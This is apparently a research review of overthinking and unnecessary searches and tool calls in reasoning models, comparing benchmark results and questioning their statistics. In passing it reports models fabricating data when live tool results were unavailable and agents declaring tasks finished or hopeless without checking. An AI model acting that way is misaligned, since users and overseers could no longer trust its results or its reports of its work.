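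To examine the long chains, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro split the reasoning of four large open models into steps and label how each step related to the previous one. Two patterns dominated: the model may find the right answer early and then keep exploring alternatives, or it works toward a single answer and commits to it only at the end. The researchers attribute overthinking to excessive checking and exploration, and they propose defining it as continuing after the expected gain from another step has fallen below a set threshold. This threshold plays the same role as the per-token penalty in the stopping rule.

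### Wasted thinking and harmful thinking

Extra thinking on an easy question can leave a correct answer unchanged. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often it lowers accuracy. They sampled 16 chains of thought for each question from six open models, cut every chain about every 256 tokens, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. For each chain, they found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy, then measured how many tokens came after it and how much accuracy had fallen by the end.

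On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy fell by 9.0 percentage points from the peak to the end. A larger share of thinking after the peak did not mean a larger fall in accuracy. On MATH500, the easiest of the four test sets, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. On GPQA, the share was 61.4% and accuracy fell by 17.0 points. Most late passages did not change accuracy, but among those that did, losses became more common relative to gains as the chains grew longer.

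The size of the harm is uncertain because picking the best of many noisy estimates favours lucky ones. An average chain was cut in about 30 places. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at every cut, the highest of 30 estimates, each from 16 answers, would still average about 75%. The method would then show a loss of 25 points even though thinking had done no harm. Chance matters most where models are unsure, as on GPQA, and very little where they are nearly always right, so the small loss on MATH500 is more trustworthy.

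Caldarella and colleagues, who separate harmful from merely verbose overthinking, found the same relation to difficulty in models that reason about images. On AI2D, a set of diagram questions on which the models scored 80% to 84%, the models reached the right answer and then abandoned it on 4% to 8% of questions. On MathVerse, a harder set of visual maths problems, the rate was between 11% and 16% for four of the five models. Stopping early shortened the chains but did not reduce these losses.

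Caldarella and colleagues also used another model to classify the errors in 4,842 of the reasoning chains that went from a correct answer to a wrong one. Misread images and faulty logic accounted for most of the errors, and arithmetic was never the leading cause. One model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although it explained that herring would increase.

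Misread images can't fully explain the losses, which also appeared in text-only models. Qwen3 reached a correct answer and then lost it on 22% of GPQA questions and on 33% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school contest. Guan and colleagues measured an average fall of only 4.9 points on AIME problems. They tested different models, but the method probably matters too. Caldarella and colleagues test for a correct answer after every line, and Qwen3 wrote an average of 373 lines per AIME problem, so they had hundreds of chances to count a correct answer that the model was only trying out.

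In both studies, excess thinking on easy questions was rarely harmful. A model that wrote less would save time and money but would hardly be more accurate.

### Too much thought or badly directed thought

On hard maths and science questions, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite fault in QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, the two models in Chen and colleagues' study. Their paper, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, calls it "underthinking", meaning that a model drops a promising line of thought too soon. On AIME problems from 2024, wrong responses were 225% longer than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. In one example, QwQ had a workable approach after 411 tokens, abandoned it, went through 24 more lines of thought and gave a guess after 7,681 tokens.

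Wang, Liu and colleagues' main evidence is that more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one line of thought that could have led to the right answer. Two reasoning models judged this after being given the correct answer. In a check on 90 responses, the judges wrongly approved about 18% of bad lines of thought. If a response contained ten bad lines and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false approval would be about 87%. The 70% figure could therefore arise even if the responses contained few good lines of thought. An intervention that made the model less likely to switch lines midway provides better evidence. It raised accuracy on hard problems, which suggests that at least some of the abandoned approaches would have worked.

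The wrong responses were the longer ones, although the word "underthinking" suggests that the model wrote too little. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes how models write overly long chains for simple problems and reason inadequately about complex ones. If "inadequately" means too few tokens, most of the counts suggest the opposite. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 154 thinking tokens per question on the easy half of Aggarwal and colleagues' benchmark and nearly 5,000 tokens in all per question on the hard half. Even Magistral-Small wrote about five times as much on the hard questions. Pu and colleagues also found that length rises clearly with difficulty, so models do recognise hard problems to some extent.

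The fault on easy questions is excess, because the model continues after it has solved the problem. On hard problems the fault is poor direction, and a larger budget would not help if the model spent the extra tokens on more switching. Both might come from a habit of starting a new approach whenever the last one ends or stalls. That habit would explain why QwQ-32B-Preview gave thirteen solutions to 2 plus 3 and followed 25 lines of thought on a contest problem without completing any, but nobody has shown that a single mechanism causes both.

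A model with a general tendency to do too much work would search too often and seldom too little. A model that instead misjudges when its work is complete might look up things it already knows and also give up on searches that were about to succeed.

### Models released in the second half of 2026

None of the tests on easy questions described here covers a model released after 2025. Guan and colleagues published in October 2026, but the six models they tested all date from 2025. Figures for newer models come from research on other subjects.

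*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of conversations about suicidal thoughts, reports how many reasoning tokens each chatbot used per reply at its default setting. Among replies that included reasoning, the median was 83 for GPT-6 Sol, 210 for Claude Opus 5.5, 488 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1,187 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 reasoned in only 38% of its replies, so its median across all replies was zero. These conversations have no answer key, and some deserve careful thought, so the counts don't measure how much of the reasoning was unnecessary.

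*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote no reasoning before 76% to 95% of its tool calls, depending on the effort setting. At the highest of the three settings, it averaged 553 reasoning tokens for an entire task, fewer than Claude Sonnet 4 used in 2025 on an average easy question. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Still, Claude Opus 5 usually acts without deliberating, so its default differs from QwQ's, and we can't predict from QwQ's thirteen solutions how long it would reason about 2 plus 3.

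## Benchmark measurements of unnecessary searches and tool calls

A search can turn up new information, while more reasoning about a problem as easy as 2 plus 3 is unlikely to. To count wasted tool calls, researchers therefore need questions on which a call cannot help. Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University used questions that have no answer. Zeng and colleagues offered models a Python interpreter for grade-school arithmetic they already get right. Both teams found many useless calls. They also report that access to the tool made some responses worse, but the size of that harm depends heavily on the model and on how the researchers measured it.

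### OverSearchQA and the cost of a correct response

OverSearchQA, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, has 1,188 questions, 594 of them unanswerable. Of these, 146 ask about the unknown, 192 rest on a false premise and 256 leave out something the answer needs. The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with similar answerable ones so that models could not tell the two halves apart by topic or length. For example, they paired "How many eggs do tigers lay?" with a question about how many cubs a tiger has. They also removed questions that a search could now settle, such as one about the death of a television character who was still alive when the question's source dataset appeared.

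Nine models answered every question once from memory and once with a search tool. Each search returned three short passages from an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and a model could search up to ten times per question. The correct response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which can mean saying that nobody knows, asking which Georgia the user means, or correcting a false premise, such as that tigers lay eggs. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. A person checked 100 of its grades on unanswerable questions and agreed with 84. In 10 of the other 16, GPT-4o-mini had marked the response as an abstention and the person had not, so the published abstention rates may be a few points too high.

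The study's measure of efficiency is tokens per correctness (TPC). Each response has a cost:

cost = generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches

TPC is the weighted total of tokens and searches across all responses, divided by the number of correct responses. A proper abstention counts as correct. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, reads 1,000 and searches once on every question. The tokens read count as 250 and the search as 500, so each response totals 950. If 60 in 100 responses are correct, TPC is about 1,583.

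Xie and colleagues base the figure of 500 output tokens per search on a search price of $5 per thousand queries and GPT-4o-mini's price of $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. The figure of 500 would be right for a model priced at $10 per million output tokens, so TPC understates the cost of searching with a cheap model.

A rising TPC is also weaker evidence of over-searching than the paper suggests. TPC rises whenever cost grows faster than the number of correct responses, even if the extra correct responses are worth the added cost. Long reasoning also raises it without any search, which is partly why o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had a TPC of 722 when answering from memory, compared with 176 for GPT-4o-mini.

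### Better answers, fewer abstentions

The table gives averages over the nine models, without and with search.

| Question type | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the unknown | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% | 400 → 813 |
| False premise | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% | 301 → 730 |
| Missing information | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% | 441 → 757 |
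| All | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% | 382 → 765 |

Search raised answer accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and lowered correct abstention by 7.0, which the paper reports as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%. The benchmark has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the overall share of correct responses rose by about three points, while the cost of each correct response doubled. At these rates, search would stop improving overall accuracy once about two-thirds of a user's questions had no answer.

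Most of the loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained correctly on 60.8% of unanswerable questions from memory but only 27.5% with search. The other eight models lost 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, gained half a point. The nine-model average therefore overstates how much search hurt abstention in most models.

Most of the failures are also unrelated to searching. Even when working from memory, the models answered nearly three-quarters of the questions that left out needed information. A model that assumes which Georgia a question means, instead of asking, has made its mistake before it searches.

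Search can turn a good response into a bad one. When asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 replied from memory that no location has ever survived scientific review. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania, as the most promising site. Because one search was enough to make the response worse, a cap on the number of searches wouldn't have prevented it.

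Most models used more resources on unanswerable questions they wrongly tried to answer than on any other kind of question. A model that doesn't identify a question as unanswerable may keep searching after each failed search.

### How many searches are too many

Xie and colleagues tested when additional searches stop helping o4-mini by raising the limit on its built-in search tool from 0 to 19 searches. They averaged its accuracy on the two halves of the benchmark.

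| Searches allowed | Correct responses | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.75% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

Accuracy on answerable questions rose until the limit reached about seven, then levelled off. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3% over the whole range. Between limits of 3 and 19, TPC almost doubled and the share of correct responses fell by 0.8 points, or about ten questions. That drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra searches helped.

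Even the useful searches took a lot of compute. Multiplying TPC by the share of correct responses gives the average compute per question, which rose from the equivalent of about 414 generated tokens with no search to about 2,840 with up to three. The share of correct responses rose by 3.45 percentage points, so each additional correct response took the equivalent of about 70,000 generated tokens. That is close to the roughly 79,000 tokens that DeepSeek-R1 used for each additional correct answer on elementary word problems in tests by Chen and colleagues.

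A flat average can hide searches that help on some questions and hurt on others. Xie and colleagues therefore also looked at single responses, although they prefer not to rely on this method. They took the questions that a model answered correctly, cut its searches short at each point and found the smallest number that still gave a correct answer. Six models averaged 0.62 searches where 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%, or roughly one extra search for every four questions. This minimum is also known only in hindsight, after checking which answers were correct.

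### What the search results contain

TPC depended heavily on the quality of the source. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with general web pages that excluded Wikipedia text, average TPC for six models rose about 3.6-fold, from 733 to 2,607, which they attribute to extra searching. Accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, to 70.1%, still ten points above what the same models achieved from memory. Some of the extra searches were probably useful, since it makes sense for a model to search again after receiving poor passages. The increase therefore reflects the poorer source at least as much as any tendency to search too much.

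Search results also influence whether a model abstains. The researchers sorted the passages that models retrieved for unanswerable questions by whether they signalled a problem with the question, for instance by reporting that the answer is unknown. The six models abstained on 89% to 99% of questions when every passage signalled a problem, and on 16% to 20% when none did. Only 13% to 22% of the passages the models retrieved signalled a problem. Encyclopaedias mostly record what people know, and few pages correct false premises, such as that tigers lay eggs.

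This comparison doesn't prove that the passages caused the abstentions. Questions that many pages describe as unanswered, such as the site of Atlantis, may be ones that models would treat as open even without those pages. In a more direct test, the researchers wrote ten passages for each question explaining why the information was unavailable and added them to the collection. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points. The researchers suspect that the search tool seldom ranked the new passages high enough for the models to see them, so the size of the true effect is uncertain.

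Earlier questions in a conversation also affect abstention and cost. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini up to eight other questions before the one they graded. After answerable questions, the model was less likely to abstain on an unanswerable one, while earlier unanswerable questions kept its abstention rate steady or raised it slightly. In both cases, cost rose with the length of the conversation.

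### Arithmetic with a Python tool

Zeng and colleagues tested whether models avoid using a tool when they don't need it. Each model attempted the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model if at least half of its attempts were right, and as complex otherwise. The model then made eight more attempts at each problem with a Python interpreter, which it could choose whether to use.

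Six models that the study classes as frontier models averaged 0.53 tool calls per simple problem, almost as many as the 0.58 they averaged per complex problem. Models trained to use tools through reinforcement learning averaged far more, with 1.42 calls per simple problem and 1.57 per complex one. One of them, ReTool-32B, called Python 3.09 times per simple problem, slightly more often than on problems it usually got wrong.

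The flat rate may be weaker evidence about the models' judgement than it appears. A problem counts as complex here if the model usually fails it, and those failures may not come from lacking a calculator. GPT-5.2 usually failed 59 problems, and Python raised its accuracy on them only from 11% to 17%. If it misread those problems, or if some answer keys were wrong, it had little reason to call Python more often. Models did make more calls on harder material. On problems from AIME, the high-school maths contest, the same six averaged 1.22 calls on simple problems and 1.81 on complex ones.

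A separate test offered only irrelevant tools, so any call was a mistake. The best models made no call 80.2% of the time, and open models 62.5%. This is the study's clearest evidence of unnecessary calls, because it doesn't depend on guessing whether a model could have answered without tools.

### Did the tool make easy problems harder?

The frontier models' accuracy on simple problems averaged 93.2% without the tool and 86.4% with it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the tool calls disturb the reasoning by adding text to the prompt without adding information.

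But the same tool-free attempts that sorted the problems also served as the baseline, and this alone can produce an apparent drop on simple problems. A problem that a model solves half the time, with or without Python, has a 64% chance of being solved at least four times in eight attempts and so counting as simple. When that happens, its tool-free score averages 61%. New attempts with the tool will average 50%, so the tool appears to lower the score by 11 points when it has no effect. When the same problem is classed as complex, its tool-free score averages 31%, and the tool appears to raise the score by 19 points. This effect would produce the published pattern of losses on simple problems and gains on complex ones.

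Combining the two groups removes the effect, because every problem then counts in both conditions. The last column below shows the combined result, calculated using the number of problems the paper gives for each group.

| Model | Simple problems | Calls per simple problem | Accuracy on simple problems, without → with tool | Accuracy on all problems, without → with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,260 | 0.10 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 95.3% → 91.5% |
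| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,123 | 0.86 | 98.0% → 86.5% | 85.2% → 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,276 | 0.98 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 96.3% → 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,137 | 0.68 | 96.4% → 79.7% | 85.5% → 76.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 1,205 | 0.09 | 95.2% → 90.2% | 89.2% → 87.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 360 | 0.44 | 71.0% → 72.8% | 36.4% → 69.7% |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 1,173 | 1.20 | 89.9% → 96.9% | 82.0% → 92.0% |

Five of the six frontier models still did worse with the tool, by 2 to 10 points. Their average loss was 8.5 points on simple problems alone but 4.4 over all problems, so about half of the apparent harm disappears when all problems are included.

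Claude Haiku 4.5 is the exception among the frontier models, and its figures are strange. Without tools it solved 36% of the problems, and 959 of 1,319 counted as complex. A model of its generation should do far better on grade-school arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1's 85.5% is also well below the 96.4% that Chen and colleagues measured on the same problems. The prompts or the scoring probably led to right or nearly right answers being marked down. If this affected the two conditions differently, it could have created part of the gap between them.

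SimpleTIR-7B, a small model, scored higher with the tool in both columns. Its developers trained it with a method that discourages useless calls, yet it called Python as often as ReTool-7B, which lost five points on simple problems. This suggests that how a model uses the tool matters more than how often it does.

In some cases, tool calls cannot explain the whole loss in accuracy. Thirteen of the AIME problems counted as simple for DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy on them fell by 24 points when it had the tool, although it made only 0.13 calls per problem. Even if every call had turned a right answer into a wrong one, its accuracy would have fallen by at most 13 points. GLM-4.6 lost nearly 16 points with 0.07 calls per problem. The rest of the loss must come from how the problems were sorted, from the different instructions that accompany a tool, or from chance in a very small set of problems.

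### Counting needless calls another way

*SMART* had earlier measured tool overuse on individual problems. Its overuse rate is the share of all questions on which a model calls a tool even though it can answer correctly without one. On GSM8K, the rate was 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for Mistral-7B. Part of this gap reflects ability, because calls on problems that a model can't solve unaided don't count as overuse. Llama solved about 82% of the problems unaided and Mistral about 51%, so Llama called Python on roughly 80% of the problems it could solve and Mistral on roughly 60%.

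The wasted calls did little harm. Llama made 2.5 calls per problem and its accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.2%, or about 280 calls for each additional correct answer. Mistral's accuracy rose by almost five points. But in tests by Zeng and colleagues, a Llama 3.1 model of about the same size lost 28 points of accuracy on simple problems. The two studies used different prompts and different ways of requesting a call, and the size of the gap suggests that these details can determine whether a tool helps or hurts.

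*SMART* also tested two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, which run GPT models through a series of planned steps. The agents were given 50 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o had solved alone and were told to use tools only if necessary. XAgent ran Python 7 times and used its file system 35 times, sometimes to save the same result again. AgentGPT ran code 16 times, in some cases after it had already given the answer. Both were about ten times slower than GPT alone. XAgent's file system use looks more like a routine built into the agent than a result of uncertainty about the arithmetic.

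### Where tool calls go wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) logged thousands of runs in which open models used search, web pages and Python, and sorted the waste into four patterns. They also argue that counting tokens or calls misses much of the computation. While a tool runs, the server may discard the intermediate results it keeps for the conversation and then have to reprocess the whole text. Each new token also takes more work as the text gets longer.

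The measure's unit is the work of reading one input token. For each turn, it counts all the text so far, plus an amount for each generated token that grows in proportion to the length of the text. For Qwen3-32B on a common type of Nvidia chip, a generated token counts as about 1 unit when the text is 500 tokens long and about 10 when it is 5,000. A long chain of thought before the first call therefore adds work to every later step, and so does a long search result. In a test on DeepSeek-V3.2, this measure correlated closely with the model's running time (0.93), whereas the number of output tokens did not.

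The most common pattern was a tool call to confirm an answer the model already had. On a lottery problem, one Qwen3 model worked out the answer, 116, checked it several times in its reasoning and then wrote a Python program to check it again. In a smaller count, Qwen3-235B-Instruct stated an answer before the call in 81% of its runs on MATH500. Those runs cost 1.77 times as much as the others. Su and colleagues treat them as inefficient but do not report how often the check changed the answer. The model got 79% of these problems right, so there were errors a check could catch.

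In the other patterns, the model wastes calls by using a tool clumsily, though it may well need the tool. DeepSeek-V3.1 switched between search and Python in 59% of its runs on a set of mixed questions, at 2.42 times the cost and with no clear gain in accuracy. In a third of its runs on AIME problems, Qwen2.5-72B wrote code that failed or did not print its result. Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model trained for web research, had learned to call a tool named "search", and its calls kept failing when the researchers renamed the tool "google_search_tool". It made about seven calls per question on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and got 4.8% right. Failures like these may plausibly explain the lost accuracy in the arithmetic tests.

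The instructions were also part of the cause. The prompt for the mixed questions told models to gather data from the web before computing and that they "MUST use python_tool to verify all calculations", so DeepSeek-V3.1 was doing what the prompt asked. If the prompt for MATH500 had a similar rule, it would explain the confirming calls there too. It would also fit the study's finding that Qwen3-235B-Instruct made 1.02 calls per problem on MATH500 and 1.10 on the 2025 AIME, although the tokens it processed rose about fourfold.

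Wrong answers cost more than right ones, even among problems of the same difficulty, though the correlation between cost and accuracy was then only −0.04. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the extra calls caused the errors, since a model that is stuck will keep trying.

### Excess without an explanation

These tests show that models make calls that cannot help, but not why. A missing penalty, misjudgement, habit and a prompt that tells the model to verify everything would all look the same in the counts. Separating these causes requires changing one while holding the rest fixed, but these benchmarks compare finished models that differ in many ways at once. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier.

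The benchmarks also don't measure how often models search for facts they reliably know, which is the closest counterpart to overthinking 2 plus 3. OverSearchQA has hundreds of answerable questions that models got right from memory, but the paper doesn't report a separate search rate for those questions. Measuring this would require first checking what each model knows and then seeing whether it searches anyway.

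## Studies that observe thinking and tool use together

The counts so far come from separate tests of thinking and of tool calls, usually on different models. A model that can do both in one response allows a more direct comparison. Longer thinking should come with more searches if the two share a cause, and with fewer if one substitutes for the other. Few researchers have tested this directly, but several have published relevant numbers.

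### Reasoning effort and search

Xie and colleagues gave o4-mini a search tool and ran it on OverSearchQA at each of its three effort settings, which guide how much computation the model uses on a request. The last column below converts TPC into the average computation per question, measured in generated tokens.

| Effort | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | TPC | Cost per question |
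|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.1% | 46.6% | 517 | 312 |
| Medium | 74.3% | 46.2% | 1,003 | 605 |
| High | 74.6% | 45.4% | 1,492 | 895 |

Xie and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning may lead models to over-search, but the rise in TPC doesn't establish this. TPC also counts reasoning tokens, which increase with the effort setting, so it would have risen even if o4-mini had run the same searches at every level. From low to high effort, the total per question rose by 583 tokens, with each search counted as 500. That increase could come from more reasoning, a little over one more search, or a mixture. Reasoning could easily account for all of it, since o4-mini already used about 414 tokens per question when it had no search tool. Xie and colleagues do not report how many searches the model made at each level.

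Higher effort used more resources but brought almost no improvement. At high effort, o4-mini answered about three more of the 594 answerable questions correctly than at low effort, and declined about seven fewer of the 594 unanswerable ones. Even these differences may be chance. In the study's main results, o4-mini ran at medium effort, its default, and scored 73.2% on answerable questions and 49.2% on unanswerable ones. Those scores differ from the medium-effort scores in the effort comparison by more than the low-effort and high-effort scores differ from each other. The higher settings were wasteful on this benchmark, but we can't tell how much of the waste was thinking and how much was searching.

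### Reasoning models against ordinary models

Xie and colleagues also conclude that over-searching is worse in reasoning models and worst in deep research systems. They report a TPC of 38,900 for o4-mini-deep-research, 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini run without a search tool. With a search tool, GPT-4o-mini's TPC was 828, so the ratio is about 47. That is still large, but results from a product designed for exhaustive research are weak evidence of how reasoning training affects a model's searching.

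A better comparison is how much the same search tool added to each model's cost. The study also lists how many passages five of the models retrieved. Each search returned three passages, so dividing by three gives the number of searches.

| Model | Type | Cost per question without search | TPC added by search | Searches per answerable question | Searches per unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
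| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 98 | 652 | 0.62 | 1.52 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 414 | 298 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Ordinary | 160 | 530 | 0.94 | 2.19 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Reasoning | 646 | 174 | not reported | not reported |
| Kimi-K2 | Ordinary | 124 | 436 | 0.61 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 162 | 460 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Search raised o4-mini's TPC by less than half as much as GPT-4o-mini's, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking's by a third as much as Qwen3-235B-Instruct's. The available search counts are consistent with this. o4-mini searched as often as GPT-4o-mini on answerable questions and 25% less often on unanswerable ones. On the questions each model got right, o4-mini averaged 0.41 searches when 0.25 would have been enough, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.83 when it needed only 0.47, so o4-mini made fewer than half as many unnecessary searches. On these figures, the reasoning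 model over-searched less, contrary to the paper's claim.

The five models with search counts allow a small test of whether models with more excess reasoning also make more excess calls. Among the four non-reasoning models, the two that used more tokens without a search tool, Qwen3-235B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B, also searched more. o4-mini, the only reasoning model, used the most tokens and searched the least. Its result fits substitution better than a common cause, but a single reasoning model is very weak evidence. o4-mini also answered more of the answerable questions correctly from memory than GPT-4o-mini did (62.5% against 57.5%), so it had slightly less need to search.

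The token figures are also inconsistent. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 1.5 searches per question across both halves of the benchmark, which should add 750 tokens, but its total is only about 450 tokens per question. Some of the models send several searches at once, and Xie and colleagues may have added tokens for only one search per batch. If so, TPC understates how much those models searched, and the search counts are a safer guide.

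To settle the question, researchers would need a different experiment. They would run one model at several effort levels, with and without a search tool, on questions it reliably answers from memory and on questions no search could answer. They would report reasoning tokens and searches separately. If searches rose with effort on those questions, that would support a common cause.

### Thinking instead of acting

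The idea that thinking displaces tool use comes mainly from work on software agents. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron and colleagues studied agents that fix bugs in real programs. Such an agent can read files, edit them and run tests, or it can reason about what would happen if it did. The researchers call this choice the reasoning-action dilemma, and they use "overthinking" to mean too much reasoning and too little acting.

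"The Danger of Overthinking" tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults reported on GitHub. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read the records of about 3,900 runs, without knowing which had succeeded, and scored each from 0 to 10 for overthinking, based on three patterns. In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning but carries out little of its plans. In rogue actions, it issues a burst of dependent steps after an error, without waiting for the result of each. In premature disengagement, it declares the task finished or hopeless without checking. Four experts also scored 20 of the runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

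Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, and ordinary models 2.2. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 points lower among ordinary models. The score also helped in choosing between attempts. OpenAI's o1, running at low effort, fixed 21.0% of the faults in single attempts, and 27.3% when the researchers ran it twice on each fault and kept the attempt with the lower score.

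These results partly support the substitution hypothesis, because an agent that predicts what a test would show instead of running it has substituted reasoning for a tool call. But o1 scored better when allowed to think more, which is evidence against thinking generally displacing acting. It averaged 2.43 at high effort and 2.77 at low effort (lower is better), and it fixed more of the faults at high effort (29.1%).

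Cuadron and colleagues describe the low-effort score as 35% higher, although their averages differ by only 14%. The scores also varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 3. If o1 made one independent attempt at each of the 500 tasks at both settings, the gap between the averages would be less than two standard errors. The result is weak evidence against the idea that reasoning substitutes for feedback, since the setting with more reasoning also relied more on feedback.

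o1 got a higher overthinking score at low effort than at high effort, but the study did not measure whether it wasted more reasoning tokens. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so Claude could judge only the agent's visible actions. The scoring also doesn't penalize excessive tool use. An agent that applies the same failed fix three times in a row gets the best possible score, 0, because it waits for feedback each time.

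Comparisons between closely related models weaken the link between reasoning training and neglect of the environment. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was trained from, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored 2.28 against 2.31 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. Smaller models trained on R1's outputs did score higher than ordinary Qwen models of the same sizes (6.7 against 5.0). Cuadron and colleagues suggest that R1's score did not rise above V3's because its reinforcement learning included little software engineering. Changing how o1 wrote its tool calls had a much larger effect than changing its effort setting. When it used OpenAI's built-in call format, its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05, and it fixed 47.7% of the faults.

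Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, found another case of models reasoning instead of calling a tool. They tested three ordinary and five reasoning models on nine kinds of agent task. On a test of choosing a tool and calling it with the right inputs, the ordinary models scored between 83% and 89%, while DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 16.22%. The researchers report that these two made up data when live results were unavailable. However, their identical scores, which didn't change when they could reflect on their failures and retry, suggest a systematic cause such as the format of the calls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a reasoning model, scored 86%. Ordinary and reasoning models did about equally well at recognising when a task needs a tool.

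### Switching thinking on and off

To separate the effect of thinking from other differences between companies' models, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran two open models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking on and off. Both models worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on five sets of tasks that included data analysis, web research and software repair. They counted turns, each consisting of one response that calls tools and the results of those calls.

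Thinking usually reduced the number of turns. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma averaged 18 turns with thinking and 109 without, and one run without thinking lasted 786 turns. Most of that gap came from repeated failed edits. Without thinking, Gemma tried to edit files 2,757 times on these tasks, and 95.4% of those attempts failed. Qwen showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

With thinking on, Qwen's thinking made up 29% to 41% of the tokens it generated. All of that text stayed in the agent's context, yet on several sets of tasks the context was about as long as it was without thinking. Thinking may have replaced extra turns, as we would expect if it substitutes for tool use. But these tasks need tools, and avoiding failed edits is different from skipping calls that were never needed.

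*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks where a call is pointless, such as naming the capital of France or predicting the output of a program that prints 2 + 3. With no instruction about when to use tools, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. The researchers then told each model to reason first about whether it needed a tool. For Qwen3-14B on easy tasks, a warning that tools are expensive lowered accuracy by 14.9 percentage points for each call avoided per task. Adding the reasoning step to the warning reduced that loss to 6.6 points.

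On hard tasks, the combination lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 34.7 points per call saved, because the model also skipped calls it needed. The two Llama models did far worse because they wrote about calling a tool but never issued a valid call. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.1% to 47.9%. Thinking reduced tool calls in these tests, but it removed useful calls along with useless ones.

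Conversely, if tool use substitutes for reasoning, giving a model tools should also shorten its reasoning. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) tests this on agents that answer questions about images, comparing each agent with its tools, without them, and with reasoning in text alone. Tools did not reliably reduce the number of tokens generated, and one agent, DeepEyesV2, often generated more with tools than in either of the other settings. Some increase is automatic because the count includes the text of the tool calls, but no consistent reduction in reasoning offset it.

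### Questions with no answer

Researchers have used unanswerable questions to study both overthinking and over-searching. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, studied overthinking by making maths problems impossible to solve. For GSM8K and MATH problems, they removed a fact that the solution needs. For SVAMP, a set of elementary problems, they paired the story from one problem with the question from another, so that a story about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. They also generated formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). Ideally, the model should point out what is missing and either stop or ask for it.

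The table gives the results for GSM8K, where each faulty problem has an intact original.

| Model | Type | Tokens, intact problem | Tokens, missing fact | Pointed out the missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Ordinary | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

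When a fact was missing, the reasoning models wrote 2.4 to 3.9 times as much, and the ordinary models wrote slightly less. The extra text mostly did not help. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 16 times as much as GPT-4o on the faulty problems but pointed out the gap about a third as often. o1 was an exception and noticed the gap more often than any other model in the table.

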